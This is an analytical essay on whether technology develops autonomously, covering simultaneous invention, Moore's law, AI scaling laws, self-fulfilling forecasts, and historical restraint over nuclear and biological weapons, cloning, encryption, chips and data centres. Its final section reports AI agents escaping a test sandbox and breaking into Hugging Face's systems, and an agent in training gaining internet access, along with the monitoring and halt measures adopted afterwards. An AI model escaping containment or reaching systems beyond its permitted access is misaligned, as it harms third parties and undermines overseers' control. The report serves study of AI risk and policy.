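The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) argues that if inventors converge as evolving species do, a very similar sequence of inventions should appear every time history is replayed from the start. Perhaps it would, if people wanted the same things in every replay. To test the claim that technology develops autonomously, we would have to replay history with people who had agreed to do without one of the inventions.

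### Isolated societies and late inventions

Societies that had no contact with one another are a better test, because they couldn't share knowledge or funding. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, street grids, dyed cotton and professional armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. But they leave out the differences. The Aztecs didn't smelt iron, and the Incas governed millions of people without writing and kept accounts on knotted cords. Many such differences weren't choices. Mexico, for example, had no large animals that could pull a plough. Such differences count against a universal order of inventions, but they don't show that a society could decide to skip one.

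Wars have separated scientists who had started with the same knowledge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects as the war went on. During the Cold War, a problem stumped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could help. He later learned that Soviet scientists had studied such problems extensively. Clancy thinks the most important ideas may still have appeared on both sides. He compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow in much the same way if history were rerun, while its branches and twigs could easily end up elsewhere.

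Some inventions came long after they became feasible, which is evidence against the idea that inventions arrive as soon as they can. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Potter used the AI system Claude to estimate how early people could have made a wide range of inventions. Most came fairly promptly. Powered flight, for instance, became feasible in the late 1880s, when engines became light and powerful enough, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late. The first stethoscope was a rolled-up sheet of paper, which a doctor could have made centuries earlier.

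Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* treats most delays as normal, including the one before penicillin that Grace cited as evidence against inevitability. An invention must be technically possible and have a market, but its arrival also depends on how much research people do, how quickly they share results, how large the market is, and whether the work is taboo. This account could explain almost any delay after the fact. People can also change several of these factors on purpose, since governments can cut research funding and professions can treat a line of work as shameful.

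The inventions Potter lists, both late and prompt, were all made eventually. Such a list can't include a useful device that nobody has ever thought of, or one that everyone abandoned before it worked, so it makes invention look more reliable than it is. The more relevant finding for AI is that inventions tend to come promptly when many people want them and are free to pursue them. This supports a forecast that superintelligence will come if it is possible and nobody interferes, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if governments interfered.

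### Moore's law as a test case

In 1965 Gordon Moore, an electronics executive who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling roughly every year. Ten years later he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Fifty years of doubling every two years would give

2,300 × 2²⁵ ≈ 77 billion

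Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, had 57 billion. Few forecasts about anything have come as close over half a century.

The historian Paul Ceruzzi thinks Moore's law shows technological determinism at work. In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), he argues that chips have improved at the same rate for decades through great political and economic changes, and that such regularity is hard to explain by social causes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie instead calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Knowing Machines* (1996), because chip firms expected their rivals to keep pace with it and so invested enough to keep pace themselves. From the 1990s the industry also published roadmaps setting out what suppliers would have to deliver and when. A company that made lenses for chip factories had good reason not to fall two years behind that schedule, but little reason to get two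 years ahead of it.

A self-fulfilling prophecy can't explain how Moore's law began, because Moore drew his first trend line before anyone could have been aiming at it. A shared target also isn't always enough to keep a trend going, since physical limits can stop it. Chip designers had planned for processors to run at ever higher speeds, but in the mid-2000s the chips got too hot, and speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz.

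The best evidence for MacKenzie's side is that keeping chip density on trend has required more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at a steady rate because companies kept hiring, and progress would have slowed if they had kept the number of researchers constant. We could learn more by checking whether progress sped up or slowed down after the industry changed the dates in its roadmaps, and whether firms that ignored the roadmaps improved at the same rate.

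The autonomy claim doesn't follow even if Ceruzzi is right that outside events hardly affected the line. As with Kurzweil's e-commerce curve, surviving a recession doesn't show that the trend would survive a deliberate attempt to stop it, and the countries that made the most advanced chips have never jointly tried to. MacKenzie's explanation leaves more room for choice, but mostly for the industry as a whole, because a single firm that stopped believing in Moore's law would have lost its customers to firms that still believed in it.

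### What scaling laws leave out

People who expect rapid progress in AI often point to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power that went into training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts text. They found that loss L falls smoothly as computing power C increases, if the developers use that power efficiently:

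L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. The formula gives a model's loss, but not which abilities the model will have at that loss. The best way to use computing power has changed too. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The team used the same computing power as an earlier model to train one a quarter of its size on more text, and the smaller model did better.

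Unlike Moore's law, which gives a forecast for a certain date, a scaling law predicts a model's loss from the computing power used to train it. Forecasting the loss for a given date therefore also requires a prediction about spending. If developers quadruple the computing power each year, the loss falls by about 7% a year. If they keep it constant, any further fall has to come from better methods or better data. These can greatly reduce the computing power needed to reach a given loss, but somebody has to pay for that research too.

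A laboratory can check a scaling law by training a few small models, and the result doesn't depend on what other companies believe. But investors can use the curve to estimate what they will get for ten times the money, which makes it easier to raise that money. To find out whether scaling laws work as a target in the way MacKenzie describes, we would need to look at how companies set their budgets. If they spent more because of the result the curve predicted, and cut back when a model fell short of it, the forecast would have partly caused the growth in computing power.

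### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Sally Wyatt (2008), in *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, distinguishes four kinds of determinism by how people use the idea:

- **Justificatory:** people use inevitability to excuse a decision, for example when an employer says that new technology has made redundancies unavoidable.
- **Descriptive:** scholars identify determinism in what others say and reject it as an explanation.
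- **Methodological:** researchers begin with the available technologies when they try to explain a society.
- **Normative:** technology has grown so large and complex that it escapes political control.

The justificatory kind matters most here because it can affect what happens next. The employer may not believe it, but staff who do are less likely to fight the redundancies, which then go ahead as predicted.

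Governments can use a race with a rival in the same way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race has begun. It can make rivals feel less secure, discourage them from cooperating, and tempt them to neglect safety to be first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would prefer leaders to describe AI as a shared project. In the late 1950s, for example, many American politicians said that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but the supposed gap helped justify a large expansion of the American arsenal, which the Soviet Union then tried to match.

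Investors can have a similar effect. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI attract money partly because they are vague and concern the distant future. A company that promises a new kind of insulin has to show that it works, but one that promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time can repeatedly miss expectations and still raise money, which helps to build whatever comes next. The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements and documents, so it can describe how belief might produce investment but not how much of the investment is due to belief. Some investors may have been persuaded by what AI systems can already do.

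Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, says that predictions about technology can fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. She notes that "spy glasses" have failed in the market before and thinks customers can make them fail again. This is a good reply to a company whose prediction depends on its customers, but a weaker one to predictions about what a handful of laboratories and governments will do. They could go ahead without the public's belief, though they would still need chips, electricity and permission to operate.

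An agreement among governments depends on what each expects the others to do. Suppose ten governments are considering a treaty to halt superintelligence, and each will sign only if it expects at least seven others to sign. They will all sign if they all expect the treaty to succeed, and none will sign if they all expect it to fail. Either forecast would come true if every government believed it, so a forecaster who called the treaty hopeless could later cite its failure as proof of good judgement. A pessimistic forecast can still be justified. If three of the ten would refuse to sign in any case, each of the remaining seven could expect at most six others to sign, and optimism wouldn't save the treaty.

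A self-fulfilling forecast can't support the autonomy claim. If superintelligence came only because people thought it was inevitable, its arrival depended on what they believed and did, so it wasn't inevitable.

Belief in inevitability could also have the opposite effect. People who expect AI to take their jobs may organise, as Jedlička suggests, and people who expect it to kill them have asked for a ban. Surveys alone can't easily establish which effect is larger. If people who call AI inevitable also oppose regulating it, they may have given up on regulation, or they may have always disliked it and found a convenient argument. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly giving readers one of two versions of an article, only one of which calls AI unstoppable, and asking whether they support a particular law. Running the experiment with legislators would be more informative,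 since they would vote on the law.

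## Whether societies have given up or limited useful technologies

Simultaneous inventions don't show what happens when people try to stop a technology, so we need cases in which somebody tried. Mechanize's founders argue that restraint works only when a substitute does much the same job or the technology's advantage comes slowly, and they think advanced AI meets neither condition.

"Restraint" can mean delaying a technology, limiting its spread so that only some have it, changing its form (for example, by allowing a quiet version and banning a loud one), or refusing it for good. Only a lasting refusal would contradict Barnett and colleagues, who allow for delay and regulation.

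People with practical worries may need less than that. Limiting the spread of AI, for instance, would help someone who fears that terrorists will misuse it, but not someone who thinks the first superintelligence will kill everyone.

### Nuclear weapons since 1963

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for restraint because they are far more powerful than any conventional weapon and a state benefits as soon as it has them. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, up from four. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists nine nuclear powers at the start of 2026.

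Nuclear programmes that governments began and never finished are better evidence of how well restraint worked than the gap between Kennedy's warning and the outcome. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he described what might happen "unless we are successful". Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17, but on either count about four in ten of the states that set out to build the bomb never got it.

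Some countries that stopped trying to build nuclear weapons did not choose to. Germany and Japan were defeated in the Second World War before they could build one, and Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Others gave in to pressure or got something in return. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop in the 1970s, when both depended on American protection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to let inspectors check their nuclear facilities.

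A defender of the rule could say that America's allies had a substitute, since an ally's bombs can deter an enemy almost as well as one's own. That fairly describes South Korea, but diplomats created the substitute by promising to defend the country. If governments can create substitutes, the rule doesn't set a fixed limit on what they can refuse. Sweden is a harder case for the rule, because it was neutral and had no formal guarantee when it dropped a serious weapons programme in the 1960s, although its leaders probably expected American help in a war.

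Fear of nuclear proliferation also helped to prevent it. A country with nuclear power stations has more of the skills needed to make weapons, so people long expected nuclear energy to lead to many more nuclear-armed states. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) calls this belief partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that held it set up controls. A country with a nuclear industry is now more likely to get caught running a secret weapons programme, and it has more to lose from sanctions. A pessimistic forecast can therefore lead people to prevent what it predicts, although it can also discourage them from trying.

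None of this has persuaded the main nuclear powers to disarm. SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals in 2025, and the world total of about 12,187 weapons is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The most ambitious attempt to keep the bomb from everyone came in 1946, when the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the United States to disarm first, and the plan failed. The spread of nuclear weapons has stayed limited for about eighty years, but the states that most wanted them got them and kept them.

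### Forgetting how to build the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could in a limited sense be uninvented, though people often say they can't be. Designers rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost when they died, and a later generation would have to work much of it out again.

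The history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, supports them. The physicists had the basic idea by early 1943 and thought the rest would be easy. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan allowed for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. One design had failed because plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples the team had tested. Much of the remaining work was practical, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

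Later programmes had trouble even with good instructions or equipment. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists needed four years to copy it. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and took several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but had no bomb after some fifteen years, partly because it lacked skilled people.

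MacKenzie acknowledges limits to this evidence. Most of these countries also had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Some of the designers he and Spinardi interviewed wanted to go on testing weapons, which gave them a reason to stress how much judgement the work requires. Countries that already had an atomic bomb mostly moved on to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. And nobody will forget that a bomb is possible, knowledge that greatly helped the programmes after the first.

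In a disarmed world where these skills had been lost, a government that wanted the bomb back would need more time and more people, and inspectors would have a better chance of catching it. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling. But they accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea from skills to the whole weapons complex, including its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. On this view, governments have to dismantle all of these to make disarmament last.

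AI would be harder to forget. Training a leading model takes experienced engineers, and some of what they know is surely tacit. But anyone with a copy of the finished model and enough chips can run it without knowing how it was built. A model that can write code and plan experiments may also help replace the engineers. A plan to let the engineers' skills fade would therefore have to deal with every surviving copy.

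### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The National Security Archive describes growing public criticism during the Vietnam War, and studies that the biologist Matthew Meselson gave to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson argued that the weapons were very risky and of little use to the United States. A disease can spread to the side that releases it, and the country already had nuclear weapons. This fits the rule well, since the advantage was doubtful and nuclear weapons were an available substitute.

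The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it did not give up biological ones. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

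The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest such programme in history. Western governments learned the details only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989. American and British officials, including George Bush and Margaret Thatcher, then pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

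By the rule, this technology should have been easy to refuse. Soviet delivery methods couldn't even reach the United States, apart from Alaska. The case shows that a good substitute doesn't guarantee restraint when officials can cheat in secret and a small group of scientists and generals wants the programme to continue.

The history of biological weapons also includes an example of how talk of an arms race might start one. Leitenberg reports that after 1969 American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. He concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the lie didn't influence the Soviet decision to cheat, but it was unlikely to encourage the Soviet Union to disarm.

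The treaty had some value because it kept America's renunciation from being one-sided. States that run such programmes also now have to hide them, which makes the programmes harder to staff, test and use as a threat. But the negotiators got the treaty by dropping inspections, which matters for anyone who wants a treaty on AI.

### Cloned and gene-edited babies

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Many countries soon banned cloning human babies, and nobody has convincingly shown that they have produced one. Human cloning is the one exception that Barnett and colleagues admit.

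Societies gave up little by refusing to clone humans, because infertile couples can use other treatments and cloning remains dangerous. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, they placed embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two surviving infants. Many doctors would have refused to try the procedure with women even if no law had stopped them.

People have refused only one use of cloning, which is to produce children. Breeders clone cattle and horses, companies clone pets, and researchers have cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Disagreement about embryo research was one reason the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty on human cloning and adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. Most successful refusals are probably this narrow, because few people who object to one result have a reason to give up the whole field. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence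 who would keep chatbots and medical AI want a similarly narrow refusal, though the same research may lead to both superintelligence and the AI they would keep.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the limit on heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA that a child will pass on. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had a safe way to keep him from passing it on. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later wrote a specific ban into its criminal law. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos too, but no other scientist announced an edited baby in the five years after the conviction.

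Editing human embryos also fits the rule. Most couples who want to avoid an inherited disease can have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and any advantage from editing would take a generation to appear. The case is more useful as an example of a limit that survived a breach. One scientist broke it, other scientists condemned him, and a court punished him. The limit could survive because the harm fell on a few children. If a single breach could kill everyone, a limit would need to be much better at preventing breaches than this one was.

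### Airliners that break the sound barrier

In March 1971 the US Congress voted to stop funding a supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise, and possible damage to the ozone layer. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land because of the sonic boom. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours.

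Ordinary jets were an excellent substitute for Concorde because they were far cheaper, though slower. Fuel prices and the small number of customers might have ended Concorde even without the US ban on supersonic flight over land. But the ban hurt the business by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which gave manufacturers less reason to design a better aircraft. We can't say how much of the long gap in supersonic travel is due to the ban and how much to ticket prices.

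The ban held for more than half a century. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it and to set noise limits instead. By then, engineers had made progress on aircraft whose boom is quieter or doesn't reach the ground. If these aircraft enter service, people will have delayed the technology and changed its form, which is arguably what the residents under the flight paths wanted.

### A bacterium that nobody has built

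Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but organisms mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

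Some of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell. They gave up little money, because mirror bacteria have no market and chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules without a living cell. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed where to set the limit. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help make drugs that last longer in the body, but building one would also bring a mirror cell closer.

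The restraint began as a promise among scientists, with no inspections, and is far too recent to count as a lasting refusal. Unusually, though, the scientists acted before anyone had the organism or had built a business on it, when a limit has the fewest opponents. This case also comes closest to the catastrophe argument, because the danger is to everyone, including the people who build the technology.

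### Limits that failed

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of failed restraint besides nuclear weapons. They say Catholic monarchs in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control the printing press by licensing and censorship but couldn't stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software spread over the internet.

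The printing example is weaker than it looks, because the monarchs used the press themselves and wanted to control what other people printed rather than give it up. They had some success, since Protestantism hardly took hold in Spain or Italy, where the Inquisition enforced the censorship. Substitutes hardly mattered, because scribes couldn't compete with presses anywhere in Europe. Places differed in how much force the authorities could use and whether a printer could find protection across the nearest border.

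Britain likewise wanted the machines for itself. From the 1770s Parliament banned exports of textile machinery, and it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and helped to build spinning machines there from memory, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. The bans may have caused part of that delay, but they couldn't keep skilled workers at home. Slater's case fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since he carried the knowledge in his head. Parliament repealed the last of the restrictions on machinery in 1843.

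Encryption was even easier to move across borders, because no machine or person had to leave the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal officials investigated him for three years over the export rules, then dropped the case without charging him. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypted telephones that would have let officials obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. In 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits. American software companies had complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals, and banks and shops needed strong encryption to do business online.

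These failures support the view that a government can't easily keep a useful technology from others once it exists. But in each case the authorities acted without their rivals' agreement and tried to control something that many people already had. We can't infer from these cases how a joint refusal would have gone if the leading countries had begun it before anyone had built the technology.

### Large gains that nobody collected

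The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. It excludes projects dropped only because they would have lost money.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers have investigated:

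- Geoengineering means cooling the planet on purpose, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the experiments that would have to come first.
- Some countries have blocked or restricted nuclear power, at an estimated cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
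- In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that doing without such trials for Covid-19 cost between 100,000 and a million lives.

The estimates are rough, but even the low ones are large. The substitutes were also worse than we would expect from the rule. Ordinary vaccine trials give the same result as challenge trials but take longer, and the purpose of using challenge trials in a pandemic was to save time. Cutting emissions, a substitute for geoengineering, costs far more than the $1 billion to $10 billion a year that AI Impacts expects geoengineering to cost.

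AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its reputation in medicine and perhaps its survival. The ethics boards that review medical research also have an incentive to be too cautious, because people blame them for approving a trial that goes wrong but seldom for blocking one that would have saved lives.

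Norms among scientists can be powerful but fragile. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering for decades. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts itself raises a serious objection to all three cases. Society stood to gain a lot, but it isn't clear that anyone in a position to act could have profited. A vaccine maker wouldn't have earned much more by finishing a month or two earlier, since the demand would still have been there later. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, not just reactor owners. So the people who held back may not have been very tempted to go ahead. AI is a stronger temptation than any of the three because AI companies expect to sell what they build.

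Nuclear power also shows that restraint can reinforce itself, because the increasing returns that favoured light-water reactors can work in reverse. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less, costs stayed high, and fewer customers wanted plants. AI Impacts doubts that limits on selling AI would slow its development in the same way, since developers might be able to make dangerous systems without deploying them widely.

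### Which cases people remember

Any list of cases reflects what its compiler was looking for. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate restraint because they don't see the technologies that were never built. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but few people know that its co-inventor, Edward Teller, also had unrealised plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, and treaties ended programmes to use the weather as a weapon.

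When historians do come across such a project, Maas adds, they may assume it was never practical, because otherwise the government would have raced to build it. Cases where restraint failed are misleading in the opposite way, because events can look inevitable in hindsight, as Roland observes, and once a weapon exists it is easy to forget the officials who nearly cancelled it.

But people who look for cases of restraint can also count too many. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need further study. Some of those he mentions in *Paths Untaken* aren't refusals. Weavers worked for thousands of years without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it. English investors stayed away from mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine,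 though Dafoe's point about batteries explains it at least as well.

The resulting estimates can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that governments and companies considered 100 dangerous technologies. They built 50, dropped 30 that didn't work or cost too much, and dropped 20 useful ones because of the danger. They therefore showed restraint with 20 of the 70 technologies they had a reason to build, or 29%. A historian who knew about all 50 that were built but only four of the 20 would get 4 out of 54, or 7%. Someone who counted every dropped technology as restraint would get 50%.

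Nobody has a complete list of the technologies societies have given up or limited, so a percentage taken from history tells us little about AI. Single cases are more useful, as long as we know what people expected to gain from the technology and why they gave it up or limited it. Maas thinks the reasons were sometimes cost or infighting between officials, but in a few cases were treaty commitments, public pressure or real concerns about risk. Those few cases are enough to refute the idea that only technical failure stops a promising weapon.

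### How AI compares

The table applies the two conditions in the rule, a close substitute and a slow or small advantage, to the main cases.

| Technology | Closest substitute | Advantage to the user | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's nuclear weapons | Quick and very large | Limited spread |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for states that had them | Doubtful | Open refusal, with secret cheating on a large scale |
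| Human cloning | Other fertility treatment | Small and slow | Refusal so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Embryo testing | Small and slow | Refusal, with a breach in 2018 |
| Supersonic airliners | Slower jets | Modest | Delay, and perhaps a changed form |
| Mirror bacteria | Chemical synthesis | Small | Refusal, but very recent |
| Geoengineering | Cutting emissions | Large, but shared with everyone | Delay |
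| Covid-19 challenge trials | Ordinary trials | Large, but mostly for the public | Delay |
| British textile machinery | Hand spinning | Quick and large | Delay of twenty years at most |
| Strong encryption | Weaker encryption | Quick and large | Limits collapsed |

The rule fits these cases reasonably well, because the leading powers never all permanently refused a technology that would have given its owner a quick and overwhelming advantage. But they have hardly ever tried to, and the clearest attempt, the American proposal of 1946, came after one of the two rivals already had the weapon. With so few attempts, the rule supports a forecast that a joint refusal would be difficult, but it can't establish that one is impossible, as the autonomy claim requires.

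Today's commercial AI has little in common with cloning or mirror bacteria. Maas notes that restraint came more easily where a project took many years to earn anything, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. He found these features missing or weaker in AI. He wrote this a few months before ChatGPT's release, and since then AI companies have made a great deal of money from the intermediate steps toward more advanced AI.

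Published models resemble encryption software, because people can copy them almost for free and no government can recall them. Training a new leading model is more like enriching uranium, because it takes an industrial effort large enough for outsiders to find. But AI Impacts points out that inspectors can soon recognise a nuclear power station under construction, whereas they may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine.

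Even a limit on AI that worked as well as the one on nuclear weapons might not be enough. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest of the world has lived with that. If AI is dangerous mainly because many people could misuse it, keeping the most capable systems in a few well-guarded places would greatly reduce the danger. But if one superintelligence could kill everyone, allowing even nine would be too dangerous, and the limit would have to hold everywhere from the start.

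However, the rule about irresistible advantages wouldn't apply to a last step that killed its builder too. Governments would then be in the position of the scientists who decided against creating mirror bacteria, except that those scientists broadly agreed about the danger and had no product to sell. Governments would have to agree while companies were still earning money from every earlier step and some government advisers still expected the last step to be the most profitable.

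## How far decisions have changed the course of AI

There is now a short record of limits on AI, too. A decision can change how fast AI improves without affecting what kind of AI companies build, who can use it, or whether anyone eventually builds superintelligence.

### Chips and building sites

Leading AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded with the H800, which had slower connections between chips. A year later the government restricted sales of that chip too.

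The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, which many commentators took as proof that the controls had failed. But in the summer of 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. That December, in its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to having less computing power for training.

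If the leading companies quadruple their computing power every year, a chip shortage that leaves a company with a quarter as much puts it a year behind, and a shortage that leaves it with a tenth as much puts it about 20 months behind. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Chinese developers can make up part of the difference by reading published research and training on the output of American models. The export controls probably slowed them, but nobody can say by how much, because Chinese companies also had less money to invest and smugglers got some restricted chips into the country.

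The controls also affected the direction of research. DeepSeek's engineers had to find methods that needed less computing power, and they published many of them. A policy meant to slow one country, not AI as a whole, may therefore have made AI a little cheaper everywhere. President Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue.

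Local opposition to data centres affects American companies directly. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these campaigns, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. These totals use the developers' announced budgets and count a project in full even if the delay is short.

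A developer who loses one site can also look for another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that would use much less water, so residents had changed the project's form and perhaps its timing.

Suppose that opponents block 20 of every 100 planned data centres and developers find new sites for 16 of them. Capacity is then 4% lower than planned. If it would otherwise quadruple every year, this is a delay of about 11 days. Even if developers replaced none of the 20, the delay would be only about two months. Opposition would matter much more if it spread quickly enough to reduce the growth rate.

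### OpenAI stops training, twice

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was also worried by early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's scale.

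The August pause didn't keep Astra from customers for long. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for the release. Ten days later Astra was on sale, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

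The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company did no training or evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an agent in training had gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the work for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

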